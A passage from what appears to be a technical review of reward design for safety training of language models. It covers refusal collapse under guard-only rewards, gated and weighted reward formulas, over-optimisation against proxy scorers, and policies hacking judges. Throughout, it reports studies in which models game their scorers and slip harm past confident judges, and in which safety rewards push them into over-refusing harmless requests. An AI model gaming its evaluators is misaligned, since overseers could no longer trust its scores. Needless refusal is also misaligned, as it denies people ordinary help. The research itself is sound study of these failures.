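The two graders nearly agree about the guard-only model but differ by 11.6 points about the hybrid one. Refusals are easy to grade, whereas grading a partial answer to a dangerous request takes judgement. The hybrid model got rid of the refusals, but its safety score was lower than the guard-only model's by 1.9 points according to WildGuard and 13.2 points according to Qwen3-235B. Neither grader is clearly right. Qwen3-235B may share some of the guard's errors, because the Qwen Team used several Qwen models, including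 a version of Qwen3-235B, to label the guard's training data, but it was still the stricter grader.

In thinking mode, the hybrid reward lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 55.9% to 51.2%, a drop the team plays down in its summary. The guard-only reward lowered accuracy to 53.1%.

### Why a refusal is the cheapest response

A scorer that measures only harm gives a refusal full marks, but it gives a careful, useful answer full marks only if it flags nothing in the answer. Refusing is therefore less risky for the policy.

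Before training, 12.9% of responses were refusals. If the safety and refusal rates cover the same prompts and WildGuard passes every refusal, another 51.8% were safe non-refusals. Refusing therefore raised the chance of passing to 100%, from 59% for non-refusals (51.8 / 87.1).

The policy could also raise that chance by learning to answer more carefully, but this takes a different answer for each prompt. Refusals begin with much the same words whatever the request, so an update that favours refusing one prompt also favours refusing others. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) lists other responses that would satisfy such a scorer. Asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, a model could reply that cocktails are sweet, or return a blank response.

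The formula derived earlier for the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every response that always passes by the same factor, so a safe answer and a refusal keep their relative shares. It therefore doesn't predict this collapse among those responses. The collapse occurs because a neural network learns general habits, and refusing passes more reliably than answering.

### What the caps of −10 and −5 change

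The hybrid formula takes the smaller of two numbers, so an unsafe response scores at most −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal scores at most −5. A refusal therefore scores higher than an unsafe response and lower than almost any safe answer.

Suppose that safe answers to a prompt have a helpfulness score of 0, and that an attempted answer is unsafe with probability q. The average reward is −10q for attempting an answer and −5 for refusing, so attempting has the higher average reward when q is below 0.5. Under the guard-only reward, refusing does whenever q is above 0. If safe answers score 2, the break-even point rises to about 0.58, where −10q + 2(1 − q) equals −5. A developer who wants a more cautious model could move the refusal cap closer to zero. With a cap of −2 and safe answers scoring 0, the policy should refuse once q exceeds 0.2.

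The −5 penalty also applies to refusals of harmful requests, which are the only requests in the training set. The policy learns to respond to them with something neither dangerous nor a refusal, such as a warning or legitimate background. A refusal that offers good alternatives gets no more reward than a bare one if the guard labels both as refusals. The product rule that Yuan and colleagues describe for GPT-5 gives the refusal with alternatives a higher reward.

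The refusal label also contains errors. On the WildGuard test set, 83.3% of the responses that the 4-billion-parameter guard labeled as refusals were refusals. If that rate held during training, about one in six of the −5 penalties would have gone to responses that were not refusals.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the hybrid reward caused the difference. Unlike the guard-only reward, the hybrid has a helpfulness score, a refusal cap and a graded penalty for harm. The helpfulness score alone might have discouraged refusals, since a preference reward model usually scores them low.

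### Does the shortcut disappear in larger models?

A related experiment suggests that the collapse depends on model size and on the shape of the reward. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) train a model to work with an output filter. Their safety reward is |t − 0.5|, where t is the probability of "unsafe" from Llama Guard 2 and 0.5 is the filter's threshold. The reward is lowest for text near the threshold and equally high for plainly safe and plainly unsafe text, because the filter can catch the unsafe text.

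Some models were trained on this reward alone, without a helpfulness score. Those with 7 to 14 billion parameters became more helpful and less harmful according to GPT-4.1, which judged the text after filtering. The smallest, with 0.5 billion, ended up refusing almost every request. The larger models may have avoided this because the reward does not favour a refusal over clear compliance, and because 3,000 of the 7,880 training prompts were harmless instructions. At least 99% of responses to harmless prompts already scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 before training, so the reward had little to change on those prompts.

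Making a model larger does not by itself stop it from exploiting a reward that favours refusals. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that take images and text as input, using a reward that strongly favoured refusals and ignored whether the answer was right. A larger model not used in training judged how often the responses exploited the reward.

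| Parameters | Reward that ignores the answer | Reward that also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The second reward checks the response for keywords from a reference answer. It made more difference at 2 billion parameters than at 32 billion, but it still changed whether training made the larger model's responses better or worse. After training with the first reward, 54.9% of the larger model's responses scored lower with the judge than the responses it gave before reinforcement learning. With the second, that share was 26.4% and the average response improved.

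Adding ambiguous prompts to the training set made the exploitation worse. With the first reward of Yao and colleagues, it raised the 2-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 42.6% to 48.1%. Kim and colleagues found that ambiguous prompts reduced refusals. The results are compatible because they scored those prompts for helpfulness, whereas Yao and colleagues' first reward favored refusing them.

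### Different rewards for different prompts

TARS, the recipe that Kim and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, leaves refusals of harmful requests unpunished and adds harmless requests to the training set. Its safety scorer is a moderation service that rates text from 0 to 1 for each of several topics, such as harassment, hate and violence, so it is close to a toxicity classifier with many labels. With s_max as the highest of these scores, the rewards are

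safety reward = 1 if s_max < 0.1, otherwise 1 − s_max

helpfulness reward = σ( preference score )

Responses to harmful prompts receive the first reward and responses to harmless prompts receive the second, but any response with broken formatting gets zero. Taking the maximum of the category scores prevents a low score for violence from offsetting a high score for hate. The threshold of 0.1 makes the reward flat for text that is already clean, so the policy gains nothing by making it cleaner.

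Kim and colleagues first trained on harmful prompts only. The reward soon reached its maximum, responses became very short, and the model refused harmless and ambiguous requests as well. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 prompts and varied the share of harmful ones from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model safer against jailbreaks but also increased its refusals of harmless prompts and shortened its reasoning. The share of harmful prompts therefore works like the weight in a weighted sum, although no single response receives both rewards.

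They compared this split with a single reward, in which the preference reward model also scored responses to harmful prompts. The two methods reached nearly the same trade-offs between safety and refusals, but the split reward covered a wider range, including safer and less helpful models that the single reward did not reach. The similar trade-offs suggest that a good preference model can provide much of the benefit of a safety scorer on harmful prompts.

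Adding ambiguous prompts, which are harmless requests that sound dangerous, had a clearer effect, with the model refusing less at the same level of safety. Kim and colleagues measured refusals on a different set of such prompts, XSTest, and used a separate classifier to judge the jailbreak attempts, so neither result relies on the training scorer.

Splitting the rewards requires reliable prompt labels. If a harmless question is labeled harmful, the policy earns full reward for refusing it. The moderation service also never checks responses to harmless prompts, so only the preference reward model discourages insults in them.

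### Paying for compliance or charging for refusals

Two designs from 2026 put a price on unnecessary refusals directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, pay for compliance. Their model can look up written safety rules before it answers. Qwen3Guard scores the response, and the reward depends on the kind of prompt:

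| Response | Harmful prompt | Sensitive but harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe and compliant | 1.5 | 1.5 |

On sensitive prompts, a refusal earns only a third of the available reward. Read literally, the formula also gives 1.0 to an unsafe but compliant response, twice the reward for a safe refusal. The design relies on sensitive prompts rarely leading to unsafe answers.

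Reinforcement learning cut Qwen3-4B's average refusal rate on five sets of harmless prompts from 16.3% to 6.0% and raised its safety from 96.0% to 98.9%. The baseline was the model after an earlier stage of supervised tuning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rewarding compliance. Qwen3Guard also provided the reward, and a larger version of it graded the results.

Cai, Zhao and colleagues charge for refusals instead. In Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, the model sees an image and a request, and may ask the user a question before it answers. For example, a photograph shows bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner, and the user asks the model to follow the instructions on the labels. Mixing the two releases chlorine gas, so the model asks whether the user plans to use one product or both. The reward is

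R = 1.0 · safe + 0.2 · helpful − 0.3 · over-refusal + 0.05 · efficiency

where efficiency is higher if the model asks fewer questions. A language model judges the safety of the answer, and the over-refusal term applies to harmless requests mixed into training. Removing one term at a time gave these results:

| Reward | Refusals of harmless requests | Dialogues with a harmful user that ended unsafely |
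|---|---|---|
| Full | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Without the over-refusal charge | 33.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the helpfulness term | 21.2% | 16.2% |

These runs are the clearest evidence that a penalty for refusals works, because they differ in only one term. They also bear on the question the Qwen comparison left open. Here the refusal penalty mattered far more than the helpfulness score, though the weight on helpfulness was small and the model could ask a question where another model might refuse.

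In early experiments Cai and colleagues gave the safety term and the over-refusal charge nearly equal weights, and the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. They publish no measurements of this and don't explain it, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. Take a set of requests that the model cannot tell apart, and let a share q of them be harmful. If we leave out the smaller terms, refusing all of them earns more than complying with all of them when

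q > w_o / (w_s + w_o)

where w_s is the weight on safety and w_o the charge for over-refusal. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, refusing pays once 23% of such requests are harmful. With equal weights, the switch comes at 50%. If a training set is split about evenly between harmful and harmless requests, small differences between batches could then push the policy first one way and then the other. On this explanation, a lopsided weight helps because it moves the switching point away from the actual mixture, and the best weights would depend on the prompts.

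*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) takes a third approach by rewarding a model both for exploring a harmful line of thought in its reasoning and for ending with a safe answer. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model refused fewer ambiguous prompts than a wide range of other models, without a loss of safety. The Qwen Team's hybrid reward, by contrast, gives −10 for unsafe reasoning even if the answer is harmless.

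### When the easier reward wins

A small penalty weight can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues found that their rule-reading model looked up the rules too often, so they tried a penalty of 0.1 for each look-up on sensitive prompts. Within 50 training steps, the model had stopped looking up rules for those prompts. This probably happened because GRPO normalizes rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can make a penalty of 0.1 count as much as a penalty of 1.0.

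Li and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of failure when rewards are added. They consider a main reward, such as one for a correct answer, and an auxiliary reward, such as one for a short answer, each either 0 or 1. An aggregation rule is symmetric if it gives the same total for earning only the main reward as for earning only the auxiliary one, as a plain sum does.

The policy in their simplified model chooses among three behaviours for one prompt:

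- The idle behaviour earns nothing.
- The auxiliary behaviour always earns the auxiliary reward, and also earns the main one with probability η.
- The main behaviour earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing if the attempt fails.

The number η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ how reliably an honest attempt succeeds. The argument then goes as follows.

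1. Both behaviours earn both rewards equally often, so that case cancels out. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary behaviour always earns one reward, while the main behaviour earns one only with probability ρ. The auxiliary behaviour's average lead is therefore (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the value of a single reward. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a single reward worth 0.5, the averages are 0.55 and 0.505, a lead of 0.045.
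2. A response's score after GRPO's normalisation never falls when its own reward rises, so the auxiliary behaviour keeps its higher average, whatever the policy's current mixture.
3. Each update makes the favoured behaviour more common. The idle behaviour dies out first. The auxiliary behaviour then gains on the main one until its probability approaches 1, even if the main behaviour began far ahead.

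Li and colleagues calculated one such path from a policy that chose the main behaviour 45% of the time and the auxiliary one 5%. The main behaviour became more likely at first, but after about 10,000 updates the policy chose the auxiliary behaviour 99% of the time. If the main reward should have 90% of the weight, the final policy's true value is 0.19, compared with 0.83 for always choosing the main behaviour.

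The theorem covers the average update without a KL penalty. A KL penalty would keep the probabilities below 1, so the theorem shows which way training pushes the policy but does not predict the final policy of every real training run.

### Why a smaller weight may not help, and the gated alternative

A developer might respond by giving the auxiliary reward a weight of 0.1 and the main one 0.9. But on a hard prompt, all eight responses may be wrong. If two of them are short, those two get a reward of 0.1 and the other six get 0. GRPO standardises these rewards to 1.73 and −0.58, as it would with any other positive weight. The weight matters only in groups where some response earns the main reward.

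Li and colleagues propose a gate that pays the auxiliary reward only when the response has earned the main one:

R = R_main · (1 + λ R_aux) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a response that earns both rewards gets 1, one that earns only the main reward gets 0.5, and one that earns only the auxiliary reward gets 0. In the same simplified model, this reward provably leads the policy to the main behaviour from any starting point, as long as that behaviour sometimes succeeds.

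To choose the main reward automatically, they train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then pick the reward whose copy moved least from the original. They reason that a reward the model can exploit through a shortcut pulls it towards text the original would almost never have written. In their tests, copies trained on auxiliary rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness.

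The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems. Pass@4 is the share of test problems that the model solves in at least one of four attempts. One auxiliary reward went to responses under 200 tokens, and the other to any negative final answer, although only about 5% of correct answers were negative.

| Reward | Pass@4, short answers rewarded | Average length in tokens | Pass@4, negative answers rewarded | Share of negative answers |
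|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

With the equal sum, the model stopped working through the problems and guessed in about nine tokens. The gate kept most of the accuracy (0.581, against 0.220 for the equal sum) and still made responses 44% shorter than training on correctness alone. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the negative-answer shortcut, but on a 1.7-billion-parameter model the same weights produced 99.9% negative answers. A Lagrangian method, related to the self-adjusting weight in Safe RLHF, scored 0.222 with the brevity reward. On programming problems, where the auxiliary reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, the sum scored 0.108 and the gate 0.585.

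### Applying the result to toxicity

None of these tests used a toxicity classifier, so the following is an inference. A refusal resembles the nine-token guess because it is short and general and gets the classifier's reward almost every time, whereas a useful answer is harder to produce. If a developer adds the two rewards with equal weight, the theorem suggests that GRPO will gradually move the model towards refusing.

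The drift should be strongest on provocative prompts. On ordinary requests, a useful answer is nearly always non-toxic, so η is close to 1 and the auxiliary behaviour's lead almost vanishes. With ρ at 0.9, the factor (1 − η)(1 − ρ) is 0.001 for η = 0.99 and 0.05 for η = 0.5. This fits the collapses that Kim and colleagues and the Qwen Team saw when they trained only on harmful prompts, although those runs used a safety reward alone and so don't test the theorem. So using provocative prompts gives the model something to learn from a toxicity reward, but it also makes refusal a more attractive shortcut.

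The gate does not carry over directly, because a developer has to choose the main reward. In the insulting email example, suppose helpfulness h is the main reward, safety s is the auxiliary one, and λ = 1. The civil reply earns 0.68, the insulting reply 0.52 and the refusal 0.15. Refusing no longer earns a high reward, but the witty insulting reply still earns most of the reward. Raising λ to 9 lowers its reward to 0.18, and as λ grows the formula approaches the product h · s.

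If safety is the main reward and λ = 1, the civil reply earns 0.81, the refusal 0.57 and the insulting reply 0.10. This removes the incentive to insult, but a refusal again earns a large and reliable reward. On prompts where attempts to help often fail the classifier, refusing could earn a higher reward than trying. Choosing between the two rewards automatically might not solve this problem either, since Li and colleagues tested that method only where correctness was the obvious goal.

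## What happens to the scorer while a model is trained against it

A refusal correctly gets a high safety score because it is harmless. But a policy can also score well when the scorer wrongly rates a harmful response as safe, and training then makes similar responses more common. Over-optimisation is training so hard on a proxy score that the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

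### How selection favours a scorer's mistakes

Suppose a policy has 100 equally likely responses to a provocative prompt. Eighty are harmless, and a toxicity classifier scores each 0.01. Eighteen are abusive and score 0.9. The last two are also abusive but score 0.001, lower than the harmless ones. With the logit margin as the reward, the formula derived earlier multiplies each response's probability by the classifier's odds that it is non-toxic, raised to the power 1/β, so a smaller β means more optimization pressure.

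| Pressure | Average margin | Abuse the classifier catches | Abuse it misses | All abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| β = 3 | 4.6 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| β = 1 | 5.1 | 0.02% | 20.1% | 20.2% |
| β = 0.5 | 6.3 | practically 0 | 71.8% | 71.8% |

The average margin rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Abuse first falls by almost two-thirds because the classifier judges most responses correctly. Once the model has stopped producing the abuse that the classifier catches, it can raise the score further only by choosing the two responses that the classifier misjudges.

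The result depends on the missed abusive responses scoring better than the harmless ones. If both scored 0.01, strong pressure would leave 2 abusive responses among 82. Abuse would fall from 20% to 2.4%, but the classifier would miss all the abuse that remained.

### The proxy and the gold model

Measuring over-optimisation requires a trustworthy measure of quality throughout training, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI instead used a preference reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the result with the gold model.

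They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β_G d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β_G log d)

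Here α measures the early gain and β_G the later damage (β_G is not the KL coefficient β). The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α / (2β_G) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

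Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score of a selected response then rises in proportion to its proxy score, with the factor

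Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, and the gain never reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal they observed mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, where patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

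Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of training data can support. In their simplified model, responses have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. The scorer learns from M comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt at hand. Whatever method the developer uses, the gain in true quality is at most

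σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL divergence allowed. The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't improve much. The second applies because the comparisons carry no information about responses that do not appear in them. It follows that the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 37% if p = 1.

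Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They selected or reweighted up to 8,192 sampled responses per prompt and did not train a policy. The best gold score followed the predicted curve closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Neither study tested toxicity classifiers. If the formula carries over to them, a classifier trained on reader comments has a small effective p for chat answers, so even millions of labels might support only modest optimisation.

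### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty is supposed to keep a policy's outputs within the range where the scorer is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size.

They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the scorer's error. The proof constructs a policy that behaves exactly like the reference policy most of the time. With a small probability c/t, it gives a response whose reward exceeds a large number t. This raises the average reward by about c or more. The KL cost is approximately

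(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

where P(U > t) is how often the reference policy earns a reward above t.

If c = 1 and this probability is t⁻³, which is a heavy tail, the policy gains one unit of average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 and below 0.00003 nats at t = 1,000,000. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the divergence would stay near 1 nat however large t became. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies therefore earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no more useful than it.

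The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could still bring real improvement. They also tested two open preference reward models for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences and searching for sequences with unusually high scores. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. Using the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

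Weakening the KL penalty keeps improving responses if the scorer's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, provided true value has no upper limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, probably because the errors depend on the quality of the response. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value, V, follows a standard normal distribution and the scorer makes random errors only when V is between −1 and 1. The most extreme scores then come from mediocre responses, and selecting for them yields an average true value of zero.

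### What this suggests about logits and probabilities

Kwa and colleagues studied preference reward models and did not measure the tails of a toxicity classifier, so applying their result here is an inference. The raw logit and the margin are unbounded, so their errors could be heavy-tailed. The probability and the log-probability have a maximum, so they cannot produce the rare, enormous rewards that the proof requires.

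For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2). At the heavy-tailed example's KL divergence of 0.013 nats, the gain is at most about 0.08. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, but that clipping can do harm where extreme values are real, as with a trading agent's profits. This matters little for toxicity, since nobody needs a reward that distinguishes a clean text from an even cleaner one.

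A bounded reward delays ordinary over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it. In the example with 100 responses, using the margin as the reward at β = 0.1 would make practically every response abusive, while the probability form at the same β would leave 2.7% abusive. At β = 0.001 the probability form would fail too, because the slightly higher reward it gives the two misjudged responses would then determine which responses the model produces. Adding a bounded toxicity score to an unbounded preference score also leaves any tail in the preference score in place.

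### Judges whose mistakes can be counted

Mathematics problems have known answers, so a researcher can count how often a scorer accepts a wrong answer without relying on another scorer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems using GRPO. A frozen language model judged each solution, given the problem but not the correct answer. The reward was the judge's "Yes" logit minus its "No" logit, rescaled and passed through a sigmoid to give a probability. Wang used no KL penalty.

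The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that solved 33% of 200 unseen problems before training. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Judge | AUC before training | Answers the judge accepts | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
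| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but accuracy did not improve with any of them. The least accurate judges came to accept nearly every answer, while the policy lost its ability to solve the problems. The higher a judge's AUC, the less the policy tended to fool it (rank correlation −0.69 across all 12 pairings of judge and policy).

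In a control run that used the correct answer as the reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy gained no detectable accuracy from the control, so its flat accuracy under the best judge may reflect the short training run, although its steep falls under the weaker judges do not. Wang also tested whether a judge fails faster when it is only slightly more capable than the policy. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the pairing with the larger capability gap failed sooner. The judge's own accuracy therefore seemed to matter more than the gap, though 12 pairings are too few to settle the question.

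### The share and the amount of missed harm

The same measurement is harder for safety, which has no answer key. The most direct study is *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026). Jev is a commercial judge that takes a fixed yes-or-no question about a response and returns a probability. In this study, the question was whether the response meaningfully helps cause harm, including through hateful or harassing content, so it covers more than toxicity.

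Services that use such judges often have a confidence gate, which accepts confident verdicts and sends uncertain ones to a stronger judge. Lee and colleagues set the gate at 0.93, the lowest threshold at which the judge's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration examples. A confident miss is a harmful response that the judge rates safe with at least that confidence, so it never reaches the stronger judge.

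Before any training, Jev confidently missed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) in a test on human-labelled responses. It raised no confident false alarms, so all its confident mistakes favoured a policy that writes harmful text. Raising the gate to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9% but would have sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps of 32 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the set, and the rest were borderline or ordinary requests. The reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm on harmful prompts and 1 minus its probability of a refusal on the others. Some runs also rewarded helpfulness on those other prompts.

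Lee and colleagues measured passed harm with two reference judges that took no part in the reward, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They tracked its amount, which is confident misses as a percentage of all responses to harmful prompts, and its share, which is confident misses as a percentage of only the harmful responses. The amount equals the overall rate of harm times the share, so it can fall while the share rises.

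The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 for Llama, according to Qwen3Guard. Each reward had two runs.

| Reward | All harmful responses | Amount of passed harm | Share of harm that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14.3% → 18.1% |
| Jev's probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Probability plus helpfulness, run 1 | 7.7% → 3.0% | 1.25% → 0.47% | 16.1% → 15.2% |
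| Probability plus helpfulness, run 2 | 13.2% → 1.7% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 10.9% → 27.8% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14.1% → 23.9% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10.3% → 30.2% |
| WildGuard's probability, run 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 3.1% → 55.2% |
| WildGuard's probability, run 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.5% → 33.0% |

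Across both models, 11 runs used Jev's probability as the reward. According to Qwen3Guard, the amount of harm that Jev passed fell in all 11, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. As a share of the remaining harm, it rose in nine. Lee and colleagues call this pattern concentration, because training removed the harm Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. With gpt-oss-120b as the reference, the amount fell in 10 of the 11 runs.

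The simple selection argument predicts a slightly worse result, since removing only the caught harm should make the missed harm a little more common. The difference is probably due to generalisation, because a policy that learns to avoid the harmful responses Jev catches will also write fewer of the similar ones Jev misses.

The models became much safer on outside tests. For Llama with the helpfulness term, attack success on HarmBench, which has its own classifier, fell from 0.287 to 0.017 in one run and 0.033 in the other. On everyday instructions, gpt-oss-120b preferred these models' answers to the original model's in 59% and 53% of comparisons, against 23% and 34% without the helpfulness term. But over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 29% to 43% in one of the two runs. For Qwen, the same reward raised it from 18% to 70% in one run and 27% in the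 other.

### The same score as a yes/no reward

The yes/no reward was 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With this change alone, passed harm on Llama rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Both increases were significant and met Lee and colleagues' criterion for escape, in which the policy moves more of its harm to where the judge is confidently wrong. They did not test this reward on Qwen.

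HarmBench attack success still fell, to 0.163 and 0.167, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have approved the yes/no reward. The increase in passed harm was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, in an analysis that Lee and colleagues added after seeing the results. Judgments by gpt-oss-120b showed no significant change on those prompts.

Part of the reason is probably that a response with a 40% probability of harm gets the same reward as one with 1%. Ties are also more common, and GRPO learns nothing from them. On Llama, all eight responses to a harmful prompt had the same reward in 92% of cases, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. Lee and colleagues also point out that rewards varied much more within the remaining groups, with a standard deviation of 0.41 against 0.06. This difference may matter less than it seems, because their runs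 normalised rewards within each group.

### A different judge, and what people thought

In two Llama runs, WildGuard's probabilities replaced Jev's as the reward. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount of harm that passed the scorer stayed roughly flat. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, it rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%) but not in the other (from 1.18% to 1.54%). The two reference judges disagreed about the same responses, and Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 late responses in question as unsafe. Scores on StrongREJECT, another test of compliance with harmful requests, also ended worse than the original model's in both runs. Using probabilities as the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't escape the scorer. The evidence is thin, though, since only one run reached significance and people did not check these responses.

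For Jev, two human annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. Sixty were responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was harmful for only 13.3% of those 60 (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). The reference judges had therefore overstated the level of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

The annotators also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.21, and no confident miss was labeled harmful by both annotators. The remaining misses seem to lie near a boundary that people also find unclear. The audit covers only the end of training, so it can't confirm that the amount of passed harm fell, and that finding still rests on the reference judges.

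### Adding more scorers

A scorer kept out of the reward can reveal over-optimisation if its mistakes differ from the reward's. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) graded its policies both with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward and with a general language model that had not seen the data. The general model detected more cases in which further training made the policy worse, so a larger evaluator does not make up for shared training data.

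Developers can also average several scorers in the reward, hoping that their mistakes cancel out. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds and combined them in groups of five. When a single model picked the best of several summaries, its choice beat the untuned policy's summary 85.3% of the time. Five models that shared their pretraining, the initial training on general text, reached 87.3%, and five that had been pretrained separately reached 90%. The policy still exploited errors that all five shared. For example, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human data.

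Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain how much a shared error limits an average. If J scorers have errors of equal variance with an average correlation ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1) ρ)

independent scorers. In one of their audits, four judges were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

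Scorers can agree and all be wrong. Adding the same amount to every scorer's error and subtracting it from the true quality leaves all the scores unchanged, so no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. To detect one, a developer needs an outside reference, such as a human label or a checkable answer. If the reference is noisy, its noise looks like an error shared by all the scorers. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors would fix this, but the two reference models they tried had a rank correlation of only 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

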